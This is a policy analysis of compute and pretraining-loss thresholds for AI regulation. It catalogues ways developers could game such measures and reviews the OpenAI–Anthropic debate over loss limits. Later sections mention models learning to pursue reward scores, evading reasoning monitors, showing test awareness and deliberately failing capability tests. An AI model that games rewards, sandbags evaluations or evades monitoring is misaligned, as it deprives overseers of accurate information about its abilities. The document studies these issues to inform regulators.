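In knowledge distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The developer still has to train a teacher or get access to one, but leading developers often want a large model anyway and distil it into versions that cost less to run. Meta, for example, distilled two of its Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Distillation adds little cost for such companies.

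Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut compute by a factor of up to about ten. They include two related methods from reinforcement learning: kickstarting, in which a student learns from trained agents and may surpass them, and reincarnation, which uses earlier agents to speed up the training of a new one. In one experiment, a kickstarted agent needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match the performance of an agent trained from scratch.

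The tenfold figure is less well supported for language models. Some of the examples behind it show only that a student was smaller than its teacher, not that it was equally capable. In the paper's direct comparison of language models trained with and without distillation, the best students reached the same performance with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. That would still bring a model from 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to below the EU's threshold with no loss of performance.

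The most worrying case is a developer that trains a teacher model above the compute threshold, never releases it, and sells a student model distilled from it that falls below the threshold. The EU's guidelines do not count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. Two other passages in the guidelines might still apply. The European Commission treats all later development of a model by the same provider as part of one model, and mentions distillation as a reason for this broad view. It also treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product. It is not clear that either passage would cover the student.

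Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies:

- **Cover every student whose teacher is above the line**, whether or not the developer released the teacher.
- **Lower the line for reused models** in proportion to the compute saved. With a tenfold saving, the line would be 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States.

The second remedy applies the correction from the previous section only to models that used a particular route, so other developers would not face a stricter threshold. But the regulator would have to know who used distillation, which gives developers something new to conceal. Judging by the 60% figure, a tenfold reduction would also probably cover many student models wrongly. The first remedy needs no estimate of the saving and seems better, although it would also cover very small student models that pose little danger.

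### Expanding a smaller model

A developer can also train a small model, add new parameters to it and continue training the larger model. Because part of the network is already trained, the larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos collect experiments in which this saved between 20% and 76% of the compute, depending on the method. The main drawbacks are the engineering effort and the risk that a method tested on small models will fail on a large one.

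If the rule counts only the second stage of training, the developer can keep both stages below the threshold. The EU prevents this by counting the earlier training of any parameters that a developer reuses. Even with both stages counted, an expanded model can use less total compute than an equally capable model trained from scratch. For expanded models, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest thresholds of 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 5 × 10^25 in the United States, or 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 if the regulator wants to account for the largest reductions in compute.

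### Moving effort from training to inference

Inference is the use of a trained model to answer requests. A developer can train a weaker model and have it do more work on each request, for example by generating many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. In mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can reduce it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

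One proposal is to convert extra inference compute into equivalent training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use around 10^11 FLOP per request. If the developer raised that to 10^14, the model would count as one trained with about 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Using more compute at inference is expensive for a company with millions of customers, because it pays the additional cost on every request. But someone trying to design a weapon may need only a few good answers, which they could easily afford. If the developer has released the model's parameters, that person can also run it for as long as they like on rented computers. The developer's cost is therefore a poor guide to the danger. The regulator also cannot know during training how much inference others will use later, so it would do better to test what the model can do with a generous inference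 budget than to add inference to the training total.

### Splitting the work between firms or sites

Spreading a training run over several data centres does not change how many operations it takes. But according to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), it can make the operations harder to count and might give a developer an excuse for not knowing that it had crossed the threshold. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues in response that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is very unlikely to lie to the government about it when the lie may well be discovered. This argument is persuasive for the largest companies, whose suppliers and employees would know about the run.

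Splitting the work between firms is harder to deal with, because the law has to specify which firm counts as the model's provider. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that hires another to build a model and then sells it under its own name is the provider. If a consortium has a model built, the provider is usually its coordinator. So a company cannot avoid its duties just by using contractors.

An independent firm that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if it uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original. The European Commission chose a fraction because retraining a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than retraining a small one. With a fixed threshold, the same modification could therefore make a firm the provider of a large model but not of a small one.

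The one-third rule leaves a gap when unrelated firms train the same model in turn. Suppose one firm trains a model with 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it, and another adds 0.32 × 10^25. The finished model has taken 1.31 × 10^25 FLOP, but the first firm's model was below the line and the second firm's addition was below a third. Unless the Commission designates the model, neither firm has the duties that come with systemic risk.

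A modification can also be important without being large. According to Epoch AI, the reinforcement learning used to train DeepSeek's R1-Zero took about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining, and raised the score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. An outside firm that did the same to a public model would be well below the one-third threshold. The Commission could still treat that firm as a provider, because it describes the fraction as an indicative criterion, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But the firm would have no clear number to plan by.

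The rule handles missing information better. When a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the rule substitutes a fixed threshold. This is one third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original carries systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, it is one third of 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission normally considers a model general-purpose. If the original took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a modifier who knows the figure can use about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP before becoming a provider, 20 times as much as one who does not. Modifiers therefore usually gain by finding out. Regulators could apply the same principle to training spread over many sites by presuming a high total whenever a developer cannot document a lower one.

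### Changing the label instead of the count

A developer may also be able to leave its compute as it is and change how the law classifies its product. Yew and colleagues study this under the name "avoision", meaning conduct on the border between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. They include a strategy only if it complies with the letter of the EU's AI Act, defeats the Act's purpose and makes economic sense for the firm. They sort the strategies into three tiers:

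| What the firm tries to do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stay outside the Act's scope | Putting a person between the AI and the decision, or wrapping the AI in conventional software, so that it arguably no longer counts as an AI system |
| Qualify for an exemption | Presenting commercial work as scientific research, or releasing a model as open source while withholding what others need to use it |
| Move to a category with lighter duties | Keeping compute below the line, choosing favourable benchmarks, or defining a product's intended use so narrowly that customers take over the provider's role |

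Most of these strategies are predicted rather than observed. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the Act, which was still new, and relied mainly on parallels from other fields. For example, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that fell outside the rules. Such cases show that firms do change their products to avoid regulation, but they don't show how often AI developers will do so.

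Some estimates suggest that compliance can cost up to €400,000, or add as much as 17% to development costs. These figures give a rough idea of what exemption is worth. A firm would shorten a training run by a tenth to save €400,000, but it would not make every request 100 times more expensive to do so. The estimates may understate the value of exemption to leading developers, who probably care more about delay and disclosure than paperwork.

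The taxonomy is mainly useful to regulators as a reminder to look beyond the compute figure. Closing every gap in the definition of compute achieves little if a firm can call the same model a research project. Yew and colleagues recommend clarifying that systems with a human or software wrapper remain in scope, specifying what an open-source release must contain, and having independent parties assess risk.

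### Is compute still worth measuring?

Heim and Koessler think lawmakers should use training compute even though developers have many ways to lower the count. An early estimate gives a developer time to secure the model against theft, and a cloud company can check the amount without seeing how the model works. Compute is also harder to fake than a benchmark score, which a developer can lower without making the model much less capable. Like *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, they recommend compute only as a first filter, and would let test results determine most of the safeguards.

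They accept that the measure is crude. Compute predicts a model's error, error predicts capability, and capability predicts risk, but each link is imperfect. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from an AI developer, stresses that these links can be weak because better data and designs can raise capability without extra compute. A model with 8 billion parameters has outperformed one with 180 billion. That example compares size rather than compute, but it shows how quickly newer methods can outweigh sheer scale.

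Epoch AI, writing with policy staff at Google DeepMind (which also has an interest in the rules), argues more specifically that training compute has become a less reliable guide to capability. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute and was a reasonable guide to capability. Developers now rely much more on reasoning training, distillation, synthetic data and reward models, which the usual compute calculation undervalues or leaves out. Tools such as web search and programming environments also add capability without adding training compute.

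This objection particularly weakens Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only pretraining compute. They proposed this partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most around 14% in almost every case they knew of. Epoch AI reports that compute for reasoning training has since grown about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. A rule that excluded reasoning training would encourage developers to shift their work to it. Heim and Koessler also worried that firms would have to recount compute for every small modification. That concern remains valid, and a minimum for outside modifiers, such as the EU's one third, is a sensible way to address it.

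Defenders of compute thresholds generally reply that a filter does not have to be precise. Transformer points out that without one, regulators would have to require expensive tests for every new model, which would hurt small companies most. Epoch AI itself concedes that compute can still help identify which models deserve scrutiny, since the developers that spend the most will probably keep producing the most capable models.

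This reply works better for harmless models that a filter wrongly covers than for dangerous models that it misses. Later tests can correct the first mistake, but if a developer keeps a dangerous model below the line, nobody may ever test it. A first filter should therefore have a low line or a second way to cover models. The EU has a second way because it can designate models, but the three states do not. Transformer mentions another option from drafts of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024: covering any model whose capabilities are similar to those of models above the line. This would close most of the routes in this section at once, but somebody would have to measure capabilities.

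Hyperdimensional's newsletter article *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that laws for large banks can rely on banks wanting to grow, whereas AI companies already want to spend less on compute, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. In the terms of the previous section, some ways of lowering the count have a negative manipulation cost. Heim and Koessler reply that greater efficiency is ordinary technical progress, not circumvention. Efficiency gains that a company would have made anyway are indeed not gaming, but the resulting model is no less dangerous, so the regulator still has to update the threshold.

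### Whom the duty should bind

The routes that involve several firms raise the question of which firm should be responsible for safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak rule for the specialist that adapts a model for a particular use can make the product less safe, even though the specialist is closest to the eventual harm.

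In the basic model, a generalist develops a technology to some level of safety, and a specialist then makes it safer. Each firm's cost grows with the square of the safety improvement it makes. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue.

In the paper's numerical example, the firms reach a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. If they share revenue equally, each contributes 0.25. If the regulator then requires the specialist to reach at least 0.49, slightly below the unregulated level, the generalist can stop spending on safety, knowing that the specialist will have to reach 0.49 alone. Safety falls to 0.49, the generalist's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25, and the specialist's falls from about 0.19 to almost nothing.

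Other weak rules lower safety more. By the same formulas, any required level between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and a level just above 0.375 lowers it by a quarter. A level below 0.375 has no effect, because the generalist earns more by continuing to invest, and a level above 0.5 cannot lower safety.

Laufer and colleagues proved that at least one weak rule will backfire in this model whenever both firms receive part of the revenue. The range of harmful rules is wider when the generalist's share is larger. The proof uses the squared costs, but they expect the result to hold for costs that rise more steeply. They also found the same effect in simulations where firms invest in performance as well.

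Regulating both firms can avoid the problem. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and, with an equal split, each firm's profit rises to 0.25. Each firm would have liked the other to invest more, but neither could rely on a promise to do so without a rule that made it credible.

The result depends on customers paying for safety. They might plausibly pay more for a medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, but they may pay nothing extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon. In that case, neither firm in the theoretical model would invest in safety without regulation, so a weak rule would have no voluntary effort to displace. The backfiring effect is therefore more relevant to ordinary product safety than to catastrophic misuse.

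The EU's compute rules could still create the problem described in the model. If a firm trains a model with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and an independent firm adds 0.4 × 10^25, the second firm has added more than a third of the original compute and brought the total above the systemic-risk threshold. Only the second firm then has the systemic-risk duties, and the first has less reason to do safety work that its customer must now do anyway. Both firms would have duties if the rules required the original developer to test its model and share the results whenever it expected others to take the model over the threshold.

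### An inventory of the routes

The table below ranks the routes from lowest to highest cost for a large developer that must comply with the EU's rules. The order is a judgement based on the evidence above, since nobody has measured these costs directly. The third column shows how far a developer might reduce its total counted compute, compared with an equally or nearly equally capable model.

A developer needs a cheap route that also reduces compute enough to get under the line. A developer whose planned model is 10% above the line can use any of the first three routes at almost no cost. At twice the line, it needs distillation, expansion or a change in how it trains, and at 50 times the line it would have to rely on inference or concealment. Regulators should therefore expect the most gaming just above the line, but the most dangerous gaming probably comes from the routes in the middle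 of the table, which offer large reductions that developers can still afford.

| Route | Main cost to the developer | Possible reduction in the count | Does the danger fall? | Wording that would close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the lower of two honest estimates | Almost nothing | Up to 23% | No | Compare the top of the error range with the line |
| Train slightly less | A barely detectable loss of capability; saves money | About 13% | Hardly | None; set the line lower |
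| Publish synthetic data before using it | Rivals can use the data | About 20% for a model like phi-4 | No | Count all data the developer generated, public or not |
| Replace pretraining with reasoning training | Expertise; gains mainly in some subjects | Unknown, possibly large | No, where the gains occur | Cover models with equivalent capabilities |
| Distil from an unreleased teacher | Training the teacher, which the developer may want anyway | 60%, perhaps up to 90% | Little | Cover students whose teacher is above the line |
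| Expand a smaller model | Engineering effort and the risk of a failed run | 20% to 76% | No | Count earlier training and lower the line for expanded models |
| Let an independent firm continue the training | Shared revenue and less control over the model | Up to 25% | No | Count all earlier training, whoever did it |
| Move effort to inference | 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request | About 99% | Not for a user who can pay | Test the model with a generous inference budget |
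| Conceal training across several sites | Slower training, fines and lost reputation | Any amount | No | Presume a high total without records; check with cloud companies |
| Train a much weaker model | Lost sales | Any amount | Yes | None needed |

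## Choosing a measure that rewards safer models rather than better scores

Developers have at least ten ways to lower a model's counted compute, and only one of them, training a much weaker model, clearly makes the model less dangerous. Lowering the threshold compensates for this behaviour but doesn't change it. A regulator can also try to change it by choosing a measure that developers find easier to improve honestly than to fake.

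### Removing a danger or hiding it

In the running example, hiding one point of a model's danger score costs $1 million and exemption is worth $10 million. Suppose developers can also remove a dangerous ability, for instance by taking virology out of the training data, at $1.5 million a point. Both methods lower the score equally, so developers choose hiding because it is cheaper, and the best threshold is still 50.

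Now suppose that developers who hide points face an expected penalty equal to the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator catches them. Once this penalty exceeds $0.5 million per hidden point, hiding costs more than removal, so developers switch to removal. The developer of a model that scores 66 spends just over $9 million to make it harmless and gains an exemption worth $10 million. Removal is profitable for models scoring up to about 66.7, so the share of all models that are dangerous falls from 40% to about 33%.

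| Expected penalty per hidden point | What developers do | Best line | Models still dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hide up to 10 points | 50 | 40% |
| $0.25 million | Hide up to 8 points | 52 | 40% |
| $0.45 million | Hide up to 6.9 points | 53.1 | 40% |
| Over $0.5 million | Remove up to 6.7 points | 60 | 33% |

When developers respond by removing the danger, the regulator should leave the line at 60, because every model that gets below it really is harmless. If the line were at 50, the developer of a dangerous model would have to lower its score by more than ten points, at a cost of over $15 million, and would leave it dangerous instead. Developers of harmless models between 50 and 56.7 would pay to make them even safer, and the rule would wrongly cover the models between 56.7 and 60, which are 3.3% of the total.

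In the standard model of Hardt and colleagues, these exemptions would count as errors, because the correct classification of each AI model depends on its original features. A regulator who wants safer models has to judge each one as it is after the developer has changed it.

The best threshold jumps from about 53 to 60 when the penalty passes $0.5 million, so the regulator needs to know which response to expect from developers. If the threshold is 60 and the penalty is $0.45 million, 6.9% of all models are wrongly exempt. If the threshold is 53 and the penalty is large enough, the rule makes almost no errors, but no dangerous model becomes safer.

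Making removal cheaper also works. If publicly funded research cut the cost to just under $1 million a point, developers would remove up to ten points without a penalty, and only 30% of models would still be dangerous. Hu and colleagues showed that subsidising manipulation can leave everyone worse off, but that does not apply to a subsidy that developers can spend only on real improvement.

### Which efforts a rule can induce

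Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a rule can make people choose the valuable activity. In their model, a subject divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities, and the evaluator sees only the resulting features. Feature *i* has the value *fᵢ*(Σⱼ *αⱼᵢxⱼ*), where *xⱼ* is the effort put into activity *j* and *αⱼᵢ* is how strongly that activity affects the feature. *fᵢ* rises with effort, but never at an increasing rate. Their example is a student who can raise her marks by studying, cheating on the test or copying the homework, but who learns only by studying.

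"How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?" proves that a rule that rewards better features can induce a subject to put all her effort into one activity if and only if no mix of activities does at least as well on every feature with less effort. When such a rule exists, a weighted sum of the features is enough.

The running example fails this condition when there is only one test. A developer can remove one point for $1.5 million or get the same score by hiding one for $1 million. No scoring formula based on that test alone can make removal the better choice, so the regulator needed a penalty.

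Adding a second test can have the same effect. Suppose the regulator adds a practical laboratory task to the written questions. Removing a point of ability lowers both scores by a point and still costs $1.5 million, but a developer has to hide points on each test separately, at $1 million per point. Lowering both scores by a point through hiding therefore costs $2 million, so the condition holds.

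The weights still affect whether developers choose removal or hiding. Suppose a model scores 66 on both tests and the rule exempts models whose average is below 60. With equal weights, removal costs the developer about $9 million and hiding costs $12 million. If the written test carries 80% of the weight, hiding 7.5 points on that test alone is enough and costs only $7.5 million, so developers hide again. Removal is cheaper only if neither test has more than two thirds of the weight.

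More generally, if removing a point costs *r* and hiding it costs *h₁* on the first test, *h₂* on the second and so on, suitable weights exist when *h₁ + h₂ + … ≥ r*. The safest weights are proportional to the hiding costs. Hardt and colleagues likewise found that a feature's weight should reflect the cost of changing it.

All of this assumes that no single trick works on both tests. If a developer can train a model to fail anything that resembles a biology exam, it can lower both scores at once for $1 million, and the second test adds nothing. Regulators should therefore choose tests that require different tricks to game, which is harder than writing more questions.

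### Why the regulator needs to know causes

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows what each activity does. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) shows that this is a demanding assumption. It defines improvement causally, as a change in features that also changes the outcome the rule-maker cares about. It proves that designing rules that induce improvement is at least as hard as causal inference, because a general method for designing such rules could also be used to work out which variables cause which.

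Suppose a regulator notices that models trained on many virology papers are better at helping people make weapons. The papers may teach the models the dangerous skills. Alternatively, developers with the strongest models may collect more data of every kind, and those models could work out the same facts from general biology. Data on existing models can fit both explanations, but limiting the number of papers makes models safer only if the first is right. The direct test is to train two models that differ only in those papers. At the scale of leading models this would be very expensive, and results from small models may not hold for larger ones.

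A rule designed without causal knowledge can classify well as long as nobody responds to it. A company's revenue may predict whether it builds dangerous models, because rich companies can afford large training runs, but a company that lost half its revenue would still have the same model. Training compute helps cause capability, but so do better data and methods, which developers can substitute for compute. A test score is an effect of the ability it measures. Removing the ability lowers the score, but developers can also lower the score in ways that leave the ability intact.

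### Effort moves to what nobody measures

A measure can be causally linked to danger and still fail if developers can produce the same danger without changing the measure. Economists call this the multitask problem, from Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which studies workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. When the tasks compete for a worker's time, a bonus for the measured task takes effort away from the others. In one of the paper's examples, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

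In the simplest version there are two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. The best bonus is then proportional to

*B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)*

Here *B₁* and *B₂* are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. The ratio *C₁₂/C₂₂*, which comes from the worker's cost of effort, is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If the lost effort is worth more to the employer than the effort gained, the employer is better off paying a fixed wage, even if its measure is perfectly accurate.

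An AI limit discourages the activity it measures, so developers shift effort to other activities. The limit's benefit is the danger it prevents in the measured activity minus the danger developers add elsewhere in response. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about a limit of this kind.

### The proposal to limit pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress and a basis for safety standards. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text outside its training data, before any later training. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.73 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were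 choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki supports using loss as the measure, arguing that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a very large body of text and that other methods mainly harness this intelligence. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the dispute, Pachocki also values loss because it sums up broad ability in one number and does not reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks. A developer can also measure loss before reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good answers and actions, so loss could give early warning of abilities that nobody has yet tested for.

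Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

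The proposal came with four caveats, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

- Loss is difficult to compare between laboratories.
- It is detached from the kind of evaluation that someone could act on.
- It leaves out advances made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low it can go.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analyzed these figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI's best unreleased model has a loss of 0.732. OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent pace, compared with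 about a year and a half at the earlier pace.

The acceleration may be partly an artefact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Thezvi nevertheless thinks the acceleration is real.

Capability has not tracked loss. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses, and thezvi concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. Since early 2026, by contrast, loss has fallen much faster, but scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, have not accelerated as much, according to METR findings reported by 机器之心. A regulator could not have used loss to predict capability reliably in either period.

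### What the limit would leave out

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and praised loss as a research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as a limit, mainly that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The table gives OpenAI's published losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index, as reported by 机器之心.

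| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, largely because of reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own scale, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5.

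In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports that Kaplan describes loss as giving a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A safety limit based on loss would seldom stop a weak model, because a model with a low loss is probably capable, but it would let through models that became strong through later training.

In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, pretraining is the measured task and reinforcement learning is the unmeasured one. Developers had moved a great deal of effort into reinforcement learning before anyone proposed a limit, because it worked. A limit would give them another reason to do so, and Kaplan expects them to train smaller base models and then apply very intensive reinforcement learning. They might also move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where it would no longer count toward the limit.

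### Whether the substitute is more dangerous

This shift matters more if the replacement is riskier than pretraining, as Kaplan thinks it is. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each a task with its own reward. A mistake in one reward can teach a model to pursue scores instead of doing what its developers intended, and more intensive training amplifies the effect.

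As evidence, Kaplan cites an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. Among four models that went through later training as one group, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The models built on larger and stronger base models behaved better.

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and it is fairly weak. Four models from one company cannot show whether a stronger base model causes better behaviour, which is the question Miller and colleagues say a rule-maker has to answer. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may partly explain why it behaved well.

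Better pretraining can also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepts this but answers that the models used as monitors can improve at the same time. They may, but nobody has shown that they will keep up, and this risk is a large part of why OpenAI wants a limit.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among models with the same loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

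The reduction would be smaller if developers moved their pretraining effort into reinforcement learning. Suppose they recovered half of the lost progress, so that capability grew at 76% of its earlier speed. For every 48 units of progress the limit removed from pretraining, it would add 24 through reinforcement learning. It would still reduce the danger unless capability gained through reinforcement learning were more than twice as dangerous as the same amount gained through pretraining. The highest and lowest scores in Kaplan's audit differ by about a fifth. Nobody knows how to convert audit scores into danger, but these scores are no evidence of a twofold difference. Kaplan's figures are strong evidence that a limit on loss would be incomplete, but much weaker evidence that it would do harm.

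### How a developer could raise its loss

Developers could also game the measure itself. Under a limit, they would want a model to show a higher loss, meaning worse prediction, without making the final product less capable. Larsen and colleagues, who write for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, give an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to every token containing that letter. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text would make the model's loss infinite.

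Anyone checking the model would notice this trick, but Kaplan lists subtler ones, according to 机器之心. A developer could change how it lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) near the end of pretraining, add other training goals, or use a method that does not predict text one token at a time. It could also let the format of the test data drift from that of the training data. All of these can raise the measured loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. But a developer might do any of them for good technical reasons, and Larsen and colleagues admit that it may be unclear what counts as gaming.

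These methods cost a company very little, because customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss. When hiding is this inexpensive, moving the threshold cannot correct for it. By contrast, a company that wants a low score on a capability index has to sell a worse product or deceive the people who test the model. A capability index is therefore a better basis for a limit, provided the regulator can prevent deliberate failure on the tests.

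In the comments on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Zach Stein-Perlman thought a developer could easily raise its model's loss while barely reducing the capabilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thought most other plausible measures would be easier to game. The two views are compatible if auditors can see how a company trains its models. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to bring out any ability the developer has suppressed.

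### Comparing laboratories with different tokenizers

Laboratories could not currently compare their losses directly, even if they all reported them honestly. Each uses its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and a model with shorter tokens has less to predict with each one. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they have a lower loss per token and would appear closer to any common limit.

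In an invented example, laboratory A's tokenizer splits a 1,000-word text into 1,300 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.80 per token. Laboratory B's tokenizer splits the same text into 1,800 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.60 per token. Only B's model falls below a limit of 0.70 per token. But A's total loss is 1,040 and B's is 1,080, so A's model predicts the text slightly better.

The remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of words or characters instead of tokens. Several OpenAI staff responded to the criticism by saying that this kind of adjustment was easy and that they had not yet made a specific proposal. Davidmanheim answered that people trying in good faith to agree on a common rule should not leave others to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair. A regulator should choose the unit before setting the limit, because otherwise each company would favour the unit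 that makes its own models look furthest from the limit.

Laboratories also use different test data. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own material, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could easily build a shared test set. Under a limit on loss, developers would want to keep the test text out of their training data, because training on it would make a model look more advanced. By contrast, developers who want high benchmark scores have a reason to train on the test questions. However, a limit on loss would also give developers a reason to remove similar text from their training data, which auditors would have to watch for.

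### Whether an imperfect limit would still help

Larsen and colleagues conclude that a limit on loss would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI development. They expect auditors to notice the worst gaming, and the industry could then amend the standard. The standard would not limit later training, which they see as a reason to add further limits. They think having some standard in place would make that easier.

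Larsen and colleagues worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. Someone could steal these methods, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit ended, and capability would then rise suddenly. The delay would still give researchers more time, and relaxing the limit gradually would make the jump smaller. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict research into better pretraining methods as well. They also think current base models may already be good enough for developers to build a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone, in which case a limit on loss would not stay effective for long.

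Kaplan also wants to combine several measures: loss as an early warning, a capability index measured after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The two proposals are closer than the public argument suggests. Both sides accept that loss alone is not enough and disagree mainly about whether to adopt a limit on loss before the other measures are ready.

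Anthropic and OpenAI both have commercial interests in the choice of measure. Anthropic's best released model scores 179.4 on Anthropic's internal index and OpenAI's scores 176.4, although Anthropic tested its own models under more favourable settings. A limit on capability might therefore constrain Anthropic first, so its preference for that measure is not obviously self-serving. But OpenAI has not published a score for its strongest unreleased model, and outsiders cannot tell which company is ahead.

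### Testing a candidate measure

Before adopting a measure, a regulator can put three questions to it.

1. **If a developer changed this quantity and nothing else, would the danger change?** Correlation across existing models cannot settle this. The regulator needs an experiment, or at least a well-understood mechanism.
2. **What is the least expensive way to fake a change, and does it cost more than a real improvement?** If faking costs less, the regulator has to add a penalty or a different kind of test, or make the improvement less expensive.
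3. **How much danger could a developer add without moving the measure?** Comparing models with the same value gives a first estimate, as with GPT-4o and o3.

The answers in the table are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Measure | Link to danger | Cost of faking | Main substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | One cause of capability among several | Low just above the line, higher for large reductions | Better methods, distillation, inference |
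| Pretraining loss | Reflects the ability of the base model | Almost nothing without auditors | Reinforcement learning, tools, inference |
| General capability index | Reflects overall ability, harmful or not | High, unless the model can fail tests deliberately | Narrow dangerous skills that the index omits |
| Test of one dangerous ability | The most direct | Depends on penalties and on how varied the tests are | Other dangers, or training after the test |
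| Company revenue | None with the model itself | High | Dangerous models from small firms |

None of these measures does well on all three questions, so regulators have good reason to combine them. A rule could exempt a model only if it is below the thresholds for both compute and performance on a test of dangerous abilities. A developer that replaced compute with reinforcement learning would then still need a low test score to qualify for the exemption, and one that trained its model to score low on purpose would still have to limit its compute.

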